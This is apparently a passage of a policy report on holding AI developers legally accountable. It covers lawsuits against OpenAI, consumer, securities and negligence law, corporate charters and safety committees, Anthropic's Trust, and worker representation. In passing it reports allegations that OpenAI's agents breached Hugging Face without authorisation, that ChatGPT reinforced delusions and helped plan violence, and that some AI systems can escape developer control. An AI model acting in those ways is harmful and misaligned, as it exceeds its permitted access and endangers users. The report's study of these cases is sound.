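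The parties have spent much of their time arguing over which court should hear the case. In July it was in federal court, and Florida was asking for its return to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The state's lawyers argued that the company and Altman had publicly endorsed such limits and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). None of the three state AI laws lets an official delay a model, so an injunction would go further than they do. The motion was still pending in mid-November. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI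 spokesperson told Reuters that after Florida's filing the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but the Hugging Face breach may have too.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits also mention the company's "cyberhacking agents". OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted industry-wide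 policies.

States have used consumer law against a technology company before. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the October suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A settlement that large could change a developer's behaviour, but other developers wouldn't learn from it which safety claims are illegal.

### Nike's factories and unfair business practices

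California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Courts have never settled on a single test for "unfair". Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or recover money the company took from them, but not damages.

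In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using sweatshops in Asia. The company responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents. It said that its suppliers' workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, and that the factories complied with local laws and protected workers from abuse. Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued in 1998, alleging that Nike knew or should have known that such statements were false. His evidence included a leaked audit that Nike had commissioned, which reported illegal overtime and exposure to toxic chemicals at a factory in Vietnam.

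Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects strongly. False advertising gets no such protection. Two lower courts agreed with Nike, but in 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky, four to three. The majority treated the statements as commercial speech because a business had made them, to an audience that included its customers, about the facts of its own operations. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike settled that September by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

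A developer's claims about its own safety tests fit the California court's description well. But Kasky could sue Nike without claiming that it had harmed him, because the law then let anyone sue on the public's behalf. Voters changed the law in 2004, and private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is trying to meet that condition in its suit over the Hugging Face breach. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This may be enough, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that diverted staff time can count as a loss if an organisation spent it on its mission and not merely on preparing to sue.

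The non-profit alleges that OpenAI broke California's law against unauthorised access to computers. It also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Duball calls the case a class action, but Bot Mutiny describes a single plaintiff that wants injunctions and no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, has not sued.

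On 12 November four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the same law. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They allege five unlawful practices, including building superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. No defendant had filed a response by the next day, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

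Neither case depends on a broken promise. In the November suit, the plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These warnings could help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't show which law the companies broke by continuing.

A stronger claim might rest on a developer's duty under SB 53 to follow its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can seek a fine for violating that duty, but California courts have let private plaintiffs base claims on statutes that gave them no right to sue, unless the legislature ruled it out. A business customer that paid for a model because the developer had promised certain tests could therefore seek an injunction requiring those tests. No court appears to have decided whether SB 53 allows this.

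### Misleading investors

A company or executive commits securities fraud by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement or a misleading half-truth that a reasonable investor would consider important. Private investors must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. For widely traded shares, courts presume reliance because the market price reflects what the company has said. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can sue without proving reliance or loss.

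The SEC can sue a company for misleading investors about safety. In January 2019 a dam belonging to the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had obtained fraudulent safety certificates and then assured investors that all of its dams were certified as stable. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million.

The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can recover losses from a materially false statement in the offering documents even if the company made it honestly. Duball, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic has prepared a prospectus in which it warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If the offering documents describe its safety testing falsely, Anthropic could be liable for investors' losses.

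Suppose a listed developer worth $800 billion loses 2% of its value, or $16 billion, when investors learn that it skipped promised tests. Only people who bought shares between the false statement and the correction can claim. If they hold a tenth of the shares, they have lost $1.6 billion. To outweigh the $38 million gain from releasing a model early, the chance of having to pay that sum must exceed only

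38 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 2.4%.

But investors usually settle for a small fraction of their losses. If they accepted a twentieth, or $80 million, the chance would have to exceed 47.5%.

Securities law protects investors, not the public. If a dangerous release raised the share price, investors would have no loss to claim, however many other people the release hurt.

### Carelessness and common practice

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their injury. The plaintiff doesn't have to be a customer or have read any promise. Wildeford gives an example from AI liability researchers in which a carelessly developed system creates a computer worm that causes widespread damage.

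Promises matter in court because judges and juries often compare a defendant with others in its industry. Wildeford explains that a practice can become evidence of reasonable care once experts support it and it is common, even if it isn't universal. A voluntary commitment can therefore affect a company that never signed it. If nearly every developer checks before release whether its model can help with biological weapons, a developer that doesn't will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

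The same reasoning can protect a careless industry. SaferAI gave most safety frameworks zero for internal audit, so a developer without auditors could argue that it was no worse than its rivals. But courts don't have to accept that argument. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost two barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the appeals court still held these owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

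The Florida complaint includes counts for negligence and gross negligence, based partly on the allegedly rushed testing of GPT-4o. To win damages, the state would have to prove that proper testing would have prevented particular injuries. That may be easier to prove when a chatbot has encouraged self-harm than when a model's dangers are still hypothetical.

### The main defences

Courts separate statements of fact from "puffery", which is praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had promoted the company's ethics code while breaking it. The judges held that the code expressed aspirations and could not be objectively false. Courts would probably also treat "Safety is core to our mission" as puffery, but not "Independent experts tested this model for four weeks",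 because a plaintiff can check the dates.

A promise is harder to challenge than a claim about the past. A promise is generally deceptive only if the company didn't intend to keep it or kept presenting it as current policy after abandoning it. A plaintiff suing over Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause training would therefore need evidence that the pledge was insincere or that Anthropic had broken it before publicly dropping it.

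Injury and reliance are obstacles mainly for private plaintiffs. The FTC and state attorneys general can act against a misleading claim before it hurts anyone, which makes them better suited to cases about catastrophic risk. But they choose which cases to bring, and a settlement may reflect their political priorities.

Free speech is a defence in some of the private suits. Families of victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University say that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI has argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow has replied that the First Amendment can't shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). These arguments concern the chatbot's output. Free speech is a weaker defence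 when a company has made false claims about its own product, although an executive's essay or testimony to Congress looks less like advertising than a sales page does.

Judges also hesitate to make technical decisions that they think belong to a regulator. In 2007 a California appeals court refused to enforce nurse staffing levels across a group of nursing homes through the Unfair Competition Law, because the court would have had to do the health department's job. The companies in the November suit could argue that a freeze would require a judge to decide which models are too dangerous and then supervise five businesses. A broken promise is simpler to judge, because the court can decide whether the company ran the test it advertised without deciding whether the test was any good.

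### Would developers promise less?

Like SB 53, these defences give a company a reason to promise less, and saying nothing can be safest. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can't use the main rule against securities fraud to sue over an omission unless it made a statement misleading.

Nike's response to the Kasky case supports the worry. After the California ruling, the company withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002 and blamed the litigation. Frank warnings about AI carry a similar risk now that plaintiffs are quoting executives in court. Joint promises can also lead to lawsuits. According to Bot Mutiny, another suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down development. A company could therefore be sued both for developing AI too quickly and for agreeing to slow down.

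But companies can't stay silent about everything. Securities law requires a company going public to describe its main risks. Businesses that buy AI models ask about security before they sign a contract. SB 53 and the European code require safety documents. A developer that stopped making voluntary promises would still have to make many of these statements, and could be liable if they were false.

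The weakness in this reply is that a developer can describe a risk without promising to reduce it. Anthropic, for example, can warn investors that its agents may cause harm without committing to any tests. Liability will therefore probably change how developers word their promises more than whether they publish anything.

More careful wording could still be an improvement if companies replaced reassurance with facts. When Nike resumed reporting in 2005, it published the names and addresses of more than 700 factories that made its products, so outsiders could visit and check them. An AI developer could similarly publish the dates of its tests, the names of the outside testers and the results. Accurate statements like these carry little legal risk and would make a skipped test harder to hide.

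## Company charters, boards and attorneys general

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training by publishing a new version of its own policy. Its commitment to develop "advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" is harder to drop because it is in the company's charter, the founding document that a company files with a state. Managers can rewrite a policy quickly, but under the general rule in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board must propose a change to the charter and shareholders with a majority of the votes must approve it. Shareholders can sue directors who disregard the charter, and the state's Court of Chancery, whose judges specialise in company law, hears the case.

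Charters are usually much vaguer than policies, though. A policy can promise a month of outside testing, while a charter states a purpose, so a judge has little to measure the directors' conduct against.

### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. This means each is a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose.

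The duty is hard to breach. Under Delaware law, directors meet it if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a balancing decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Suppose a board reads a memo on a model's risks and another on a rival's coming launch, then cuts testing from four weeks to one. A judge would probably let that stand, because directors have to weigh safety but don't have to put it first.

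People the company might harm cannot sue over the balance, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. Only shareholders can sue, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The threshold keeps people from buying a single share to bring a nuisance suit, but it also prevents almost everyone from suing a large private company. When OpenAI was valued at roughly $500 billion in October 2025, a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion.

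Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), with an expected value of $1.5 trillion (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). At that value, the listing cut the stake a shareholder needs to sue from $30 billion to $2 million. A charitable foundation worried about AI could afford that stake, but it would still have to win under the lenient test, and no court appears to have held directors liable for striking the wrong balance. Anthropic has argued that public benefit status alone doesn't make directors accountable to the public.

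A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the state attorney general acts for the people it is supposed to benefit. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### The firing of Sam Altman

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it. By 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody outside the board could veto the decision.

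The directors said very little about why they had fired Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026). Many of them stood to lose money because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. Four days after the firing, Altman was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

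The board could dismiss the chief executive but could not stop employees from leaving. Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in, because holding out would have left the board supervising an almost empty company while Microsoft built the same technology with the same people and no nonprofit in charge.

It is still unclear how much safety had to do with the firing. Fortune says it was reportedly due in part to safety concerns. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, found a breakdown in trust and no concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had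 learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the distinction between safety and candour matters little, because directors need accurate information to supervise safety.

People have drawn different lessons from the crisis. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries about guardians who bear none of the costs of their decisions. He compares OpenAI's old structure with the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which its parent company, Unilever, could not easily remove. After that board opposed sales in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered". Others think the OpenAI board had too little power, since investors and staff could defeat it without casting a vote. Still others blame the board's tactics and think the directors might have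 won if they had documented their case and prepared the staff for it.

One case is not enough to settle this, but the board would have faced the financial pressure however well it explained itself. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also about the most disruptive step a board can take. A board could more easily use a power to hold back a single model, because few employees would resign over a few weeks' delay.

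### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort back to Altman's removal and return. The company first proposed ending its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

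The restructuring went through in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of it, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. The foundation also holds special shares, Class N, that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) and the commitments that Jennings announced largely match:

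1. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money.
2. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
3. The committee's chair, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and gets the information its directors get. Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must also stay off the company's board.
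4. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, a reduction of its own special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
5. The company must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter.

The first of these is stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule, under which directors may trade safety off against profit. But the directors decide what counts as a safety issue, and a director who thinks delay would let a more reckless rival take the lead can sincerely regard a fast release as the safe choice.

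Other terms leave the nonprofit's board a good deal of freedom. It alone decides whether to give up its Class N shares, and it can narrow the committee's authority if it notifies California first. An attorney general can use the notice period to go to court but cannot veto the change. At the start, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company board they were supervising.

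Critics disagree about how much OpenAI conceded. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, though it failed. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, saw two "silver linings" in the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt a deployment.

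| | Public benefit charter | OpenAI's undertakings |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it bind?** | The company's directors | The nonprofit, and the company through it |
| **What do they owe?** | A balance between profit, the people affected and the stated purpose | Attention to the mission alone on safety, a committee that can halt releases, notice and reports |
| **Who can detect a breach?** | Shareholders, from what the company discloses | The committee's chair, and state officials at regular meetings |
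| **Who decides?** | Delaware's Court of Chancery | For the memorandum, a state court in San Francisco |
| **What follows?** | Usually a court order at most | A court order; the memorandum sets no fine |

If the company released a model that the committee had told it to hold back, Kolter would know at once. The nonprofit could replace the company's directors, and Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum. Both attorneys general also have general powers over charities, which include asking a court to remove directors who betray the charity's purpose.

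If the committee never objects to a dangerous release, an attorney general has a much weaker case. Nobody would have broken the undertaking about the committee, so the attorney general would have to prove that the directors failed in their duty to the mission. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require notice, and the memorandum gives those experts no right to examine a model.

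Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the undertakings in their first year, and the committee does not appear to have announced a halt of its own. OpenAI stopped a model's rollout in September 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee was involved. The Hugging Face breach two months earlier gave the committee an obvious occasion to act. Its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could have reviewed how the company ran such tests. Bonta's investigation into the breach could draw on the undertakings as well as on SB 53.

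### Musk's lawsuit over the founding promises

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed a promise to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for the public's benefit, and he wanted the court to remove them. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She was unsure whether the founders' early emails showed that they had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use Musk's donations for a particular purpose.

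The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. The trial therefore did not establish whether a founder's emails and public statements can bind an organisation years later.

Donors who want to enforce such promises have difficulty deciding when to sue. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, with a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, growing investment from Microsoft and then the restructuring. A donor who sues at the first stage may have little evidence, but waiting for clear proof may mean missing the deadline. The attorneys general avoided much of this difficulty by getting OpenAI to sign a dated list of duties and agree in advance on which court would hear disputes.

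### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve accountability with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and are meant to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. They hold a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how this power was to grow in stages.

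The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Four of the five seats are filled, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

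The Trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is vacant. The pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the Trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. In early October its directors therefore held only three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

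The prospectus also limits what the trustees can do themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the Trust acts through the directors it elects. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace those directors before the model came out.

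The listing gave Anthropic's seven co-founders joint control of a Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute the share, and it lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public investors share the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock, so they have no comparable influence. This arrangement protects the company from the kind of investor pressure that OpenAI's board faced, but not from pressure by its own founders.

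Outsiders have long asked who could abolish the Trust. AI Lab Watch complained early on that shareholders could apparently overrule or dissolve it under terms that Anthropic had not published. Loops found no way in the charter to convert the Trust's share without the Trust's consent, and concluded that any override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of stock, which carries votes on only a few matters.

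So if the Trust's directors fired Amodei, the founders and staff might not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did, because they could use their votes. Fried's objection to guardians whom nobody can remove therefore applies less to the Trust, but the Trust is weakest in the kind of conflict that defeated OpenAI's board.

The Trust's first serious test was probably Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. The policy then in force required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Trust. The Trust had not yet filled its fourth board seat, and no trustee appears to have objected publicly. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons, but there is no public record of their advice.

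### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Developers inside larger companies have nothing comparable. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never named its members. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The internal councils that now review the laboratory's safety work answer to the company's management.

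Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, but the company's Oversight Board can overturn its decisions to remove or keep particular posts. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million. The board has no authority over the release of AI models, but it shows that a company can choose to give outsiders guaranteed funding and binding power over some of its decisions.

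Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. By May 2024 it had given up that status without announcing the change, which became public when CNBC reported it more than a year later. Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. A purpose in a charter offers little protection when one person can remove it. All three groups have promised the White House that they will try to set up a committee of independent directors, but each group's controlling shareholders can decide who sits on its board.

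### How independent are the supervisors?

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | The nonprofit's board chooses the members | Trustees choose their successors |
| **Information** | The chair attends the company's board meetings and gets the directors' papers | Advance notice of certain major actions, and whatever the directors tell it |
| **Budget** | The company must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs | Unclear; several trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere |
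| **Power to stop a release** | Direct | Only through the directors it elects |
| **Who can override it?** | The nonprofit's board, after notifying California | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

OpenAI's committee has stronger powers. It can stop a model without firing anyone, and a state official can ask a court to uphold its authority. The Trust's appointments are more independent, because Anthropic's managers aren't trustees, whereas Altman was on the nonprofit's board when the restructuring took effect.

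OpenAI's foundation also has a 26% stake in the company to protect, while Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. If halting a model reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the foundation's stake would fall by $26 billion, which it could otherwise have spent on charity. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they would have to justify the loss.

The main weakness of both bodies is their limited access to information. Kolter receives the same information as the company's directors, so if managers don't tell the board that a test was rushed, he may not find out either. The trustees are even further removed from the company's information. An outside auditor could narrow the gap if it reported directly to the committee or the Trust and management could not edit its findings first. Otherwise, each body depends on whether the employees who ran the tests dare to contact it.

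## Worker representation and protected disclosure

An employee who reports that her company skipped a promised safety test may lose her job. In almost every American state an employer can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so she needs legal protection before she speaks. Employees can get it in three ways. They can write a standard into a collective agreement, which is a contract between an employer and a union. They can elect representatives to the company's board or to a works council, a body that shares in day-to-day decisions at a workplace. An employee can also make a protected disclosure on her own, which means reporting wrongdoing under a law that forbids her employer to punish her for it.

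| | Collective agreement | Works council or employee-elected directors | Protected disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it bind?** | The employer that signed | Employers above a certain size, in countries that require it | Employers that the statute covers |
| **What do they owe?** | Whatever the agreement specifies | Information, consultation and, on some subjects, a joint decision | No retaliation against people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing |
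| **Who can detect a breach?** | Staff and union representatives | The elected representatives | Any protected employee who sees it |
| **Who decides?** | An arbitrator or a court | The board by vote; labour courts or arbitrators in works council disputes | An agency or a court |
| **What follows?** | An order to comply or to pay | Often nothing, if shareholders outvote the employees | Compensation or reinstatement for the employee |

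A whistleblower law protects the person who reports a skipped test, but the duty to run the test has to come from elsewhere, such as another statute or a collective agreement.

### How a promise becomes a term of a contract

Suppose a developer agrees with its employees' union that the safety team will have at least four weeks with every new model. Union representatives may see the test schedule, and managers may not discipline anyone for reporting a shorter test. The company then releases a model after ten days. Under a typical American agreement, the dispute would go through these stages:

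1. A tester tells her union representative, who files a formal complaint, called a grievance.
2. The union and the managers have a fixed period in which to settle it.
3. If they fail, an arbitrator whom both sides have accepted hears witnesses and examines the schedule.
4. The arbitrator can order the company to give the team its full four weeks next time and to cancel any punishment.
5. If the company ignores the order, the union can ask a federal court to enforce it. Courts rarely question an arbitrator's reading of an agreement.

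The order would probably come too late to delay the model that prompted it. But managers cannot rewrite the clause on their own until the agreement expires, usually after a few years. If Anthropic's promise to pause training had been in such an agreement, the company would have needed the union's consent to drop it early.

Collective agreements are weaker in Britain, where the law presumes that the union and the employer did not intend their agreement to be legally enforceable unless it says so in writing. Terms on matters such as pay can still become part of each employee's own contract, which the employee can sue to enforce. A right to refuse certain projects might fit into an individual contract, but a promise to test every model for four weeks would be hard to fit.

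Unions can also give legal force to standards written by others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test* proposes that employers assess the effects on staff before they use AI in decisions such as hiring, pay or dismissal, then again after six months and every year after that. A collective agreement could turn the proposal's measures, such as error rates for different groups of workers, into binding duties with a right of audit. Some agreements already cover AI. Under the one that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023, a studio cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them if material it gives them came from AI. These terms protect the people the union represents, and a union has no obvious reason to use its bargaining power for anyone else.

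### Employees on the board

Many European countries give employees a formal say in running companies, called codetermination. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) describes the German system. Staff in any workplace with at least five employees may elect a works council, which decides jointly with managers on subjects such as working hours, leave, monitoring and dismissal procedures. In larger companies, employees also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the top managers. They get a third of the seats in companies with 500 to 2,000 staff and half in companies with more than 2,000, though shareholders keep a tie-breaking vote in the latter.

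*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a change in German law to study the effects of employee directors. A simple comparison of companies with and without them would mislead, because the two groups differ in size and in much else. After the change, stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 still had to give employees a third of board seats, while those founded later were exempt unless they grew past 500 staff. The paper compares companies founded shortly before and shortly after that date. It also looks at limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform did not affect, to rule out differences that came only from a company's age.

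Employee directors had no detectable effect on wages. The study could rule out a rise of more than about 4%, whereas estimates of the wage premium for American union members usually run from 10% to 20%. The workers' share of revenue did not change either. The results contradict some economists' prediction that employees on the board would claim the returns on new machinery and so discourage companies from buying it. A summary of the work by Jäger and colleagues puts the long-term capital stock of companies with employee directors 40% to 50% higher. Jäger and Schoefer later described capital intensity more cautiously, as "if anything, slightly higher". NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* reports that employee directors did not appear to reduce shareholders' profits.

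Studies of other countries have found similarly modest effects. In 1991, Finland gave employees in companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation. Wages rose slightly, and productivity rose somewhat more. Jäger and Schoefer examined ten major reforms across 14 European democracies and found no significant effect on wages or growth, though these national estimates are imprecise. They suggest that the effects are small partly because shareholders can nearly always outvote employees and many European companies already listened to their staff.

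None of these studies measured accidents, pollution or dangerous products, so they can't show whether employee directors protect the public. They weaken the objection, though, that such directors would scare off the investment a frontier developer needs. Still, directors who could not raise the pay of the workers who elected them would probably struggle to stop a profitable release. Finland's experience suggests that their main contribution may be information. In Germany, employee directors must keep company secrets like any other director, so they could raise a skipped test with the board but normally not with a newspaper.

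Employees' interests can also conflict with the public's. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, a fraud that American regulators exposed in 2015. Nobody has shown that these representatives knew about the fraud, but having them on the board did not uncover it, and the jobs of the workers who elected them depended on selling the cars.

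Aviation is a more encouraging example. Many American airlines have agreements with their pilots' unions and the aviation regulator that let pilots report most of their own mistakes without punishment. The arrangement suits everyone because pilots share their passengers' risk of being hurt in an accident. AI testers seldom share the risk in this way, because a model may help someone attack people anywhere in the world.

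### Google's staff, from Maven to a union

Employees of AI companies have mostly used protest to influence what their employers do. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse in 2019 and published a voluntary commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that commitment from its website in February 2025. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to current and former employees, layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened the staff's bargaining position. Maven continued without Google, and Computer Weekly reports that the military has used it for targeting in the Iran war.

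In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. Staff at Google DeepMind in London then asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said that 98% of its members there had voted in favour, but that was not a vote of the whole staff. The workers made four main demands:

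- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the commitment on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics body
- an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds

On 20 May Google rejected the unions' request but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service. If such talks fail, unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal, to make recognition compulsory (Reuters, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was approaching by December. To win, the unions need more votes for recognition than against it, so 301 votes are enough if 600 people vote. Older British rules also required support from 40% of the whole group, or about 480 people.

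Winning the ballot would not force Google to discuss most of the four demands. DeepMind's lawyers argue that staff may negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, Steinhorn reports. That is nearly right for compulsory recognition, which the tribunal's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, limits to pay, hours and holidays, with consultation on training in some cases. The unions' request covered the same three subjects, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google could still agree to discuss military contracts or safety tests.

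Google's staff in Britain could try to change the company's policy by striking. Some have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work on major improvements to products such as Gemini. But British law protects strikers only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse military projects might be protected, while one to cancel the company's Pentagon contract probably would not.

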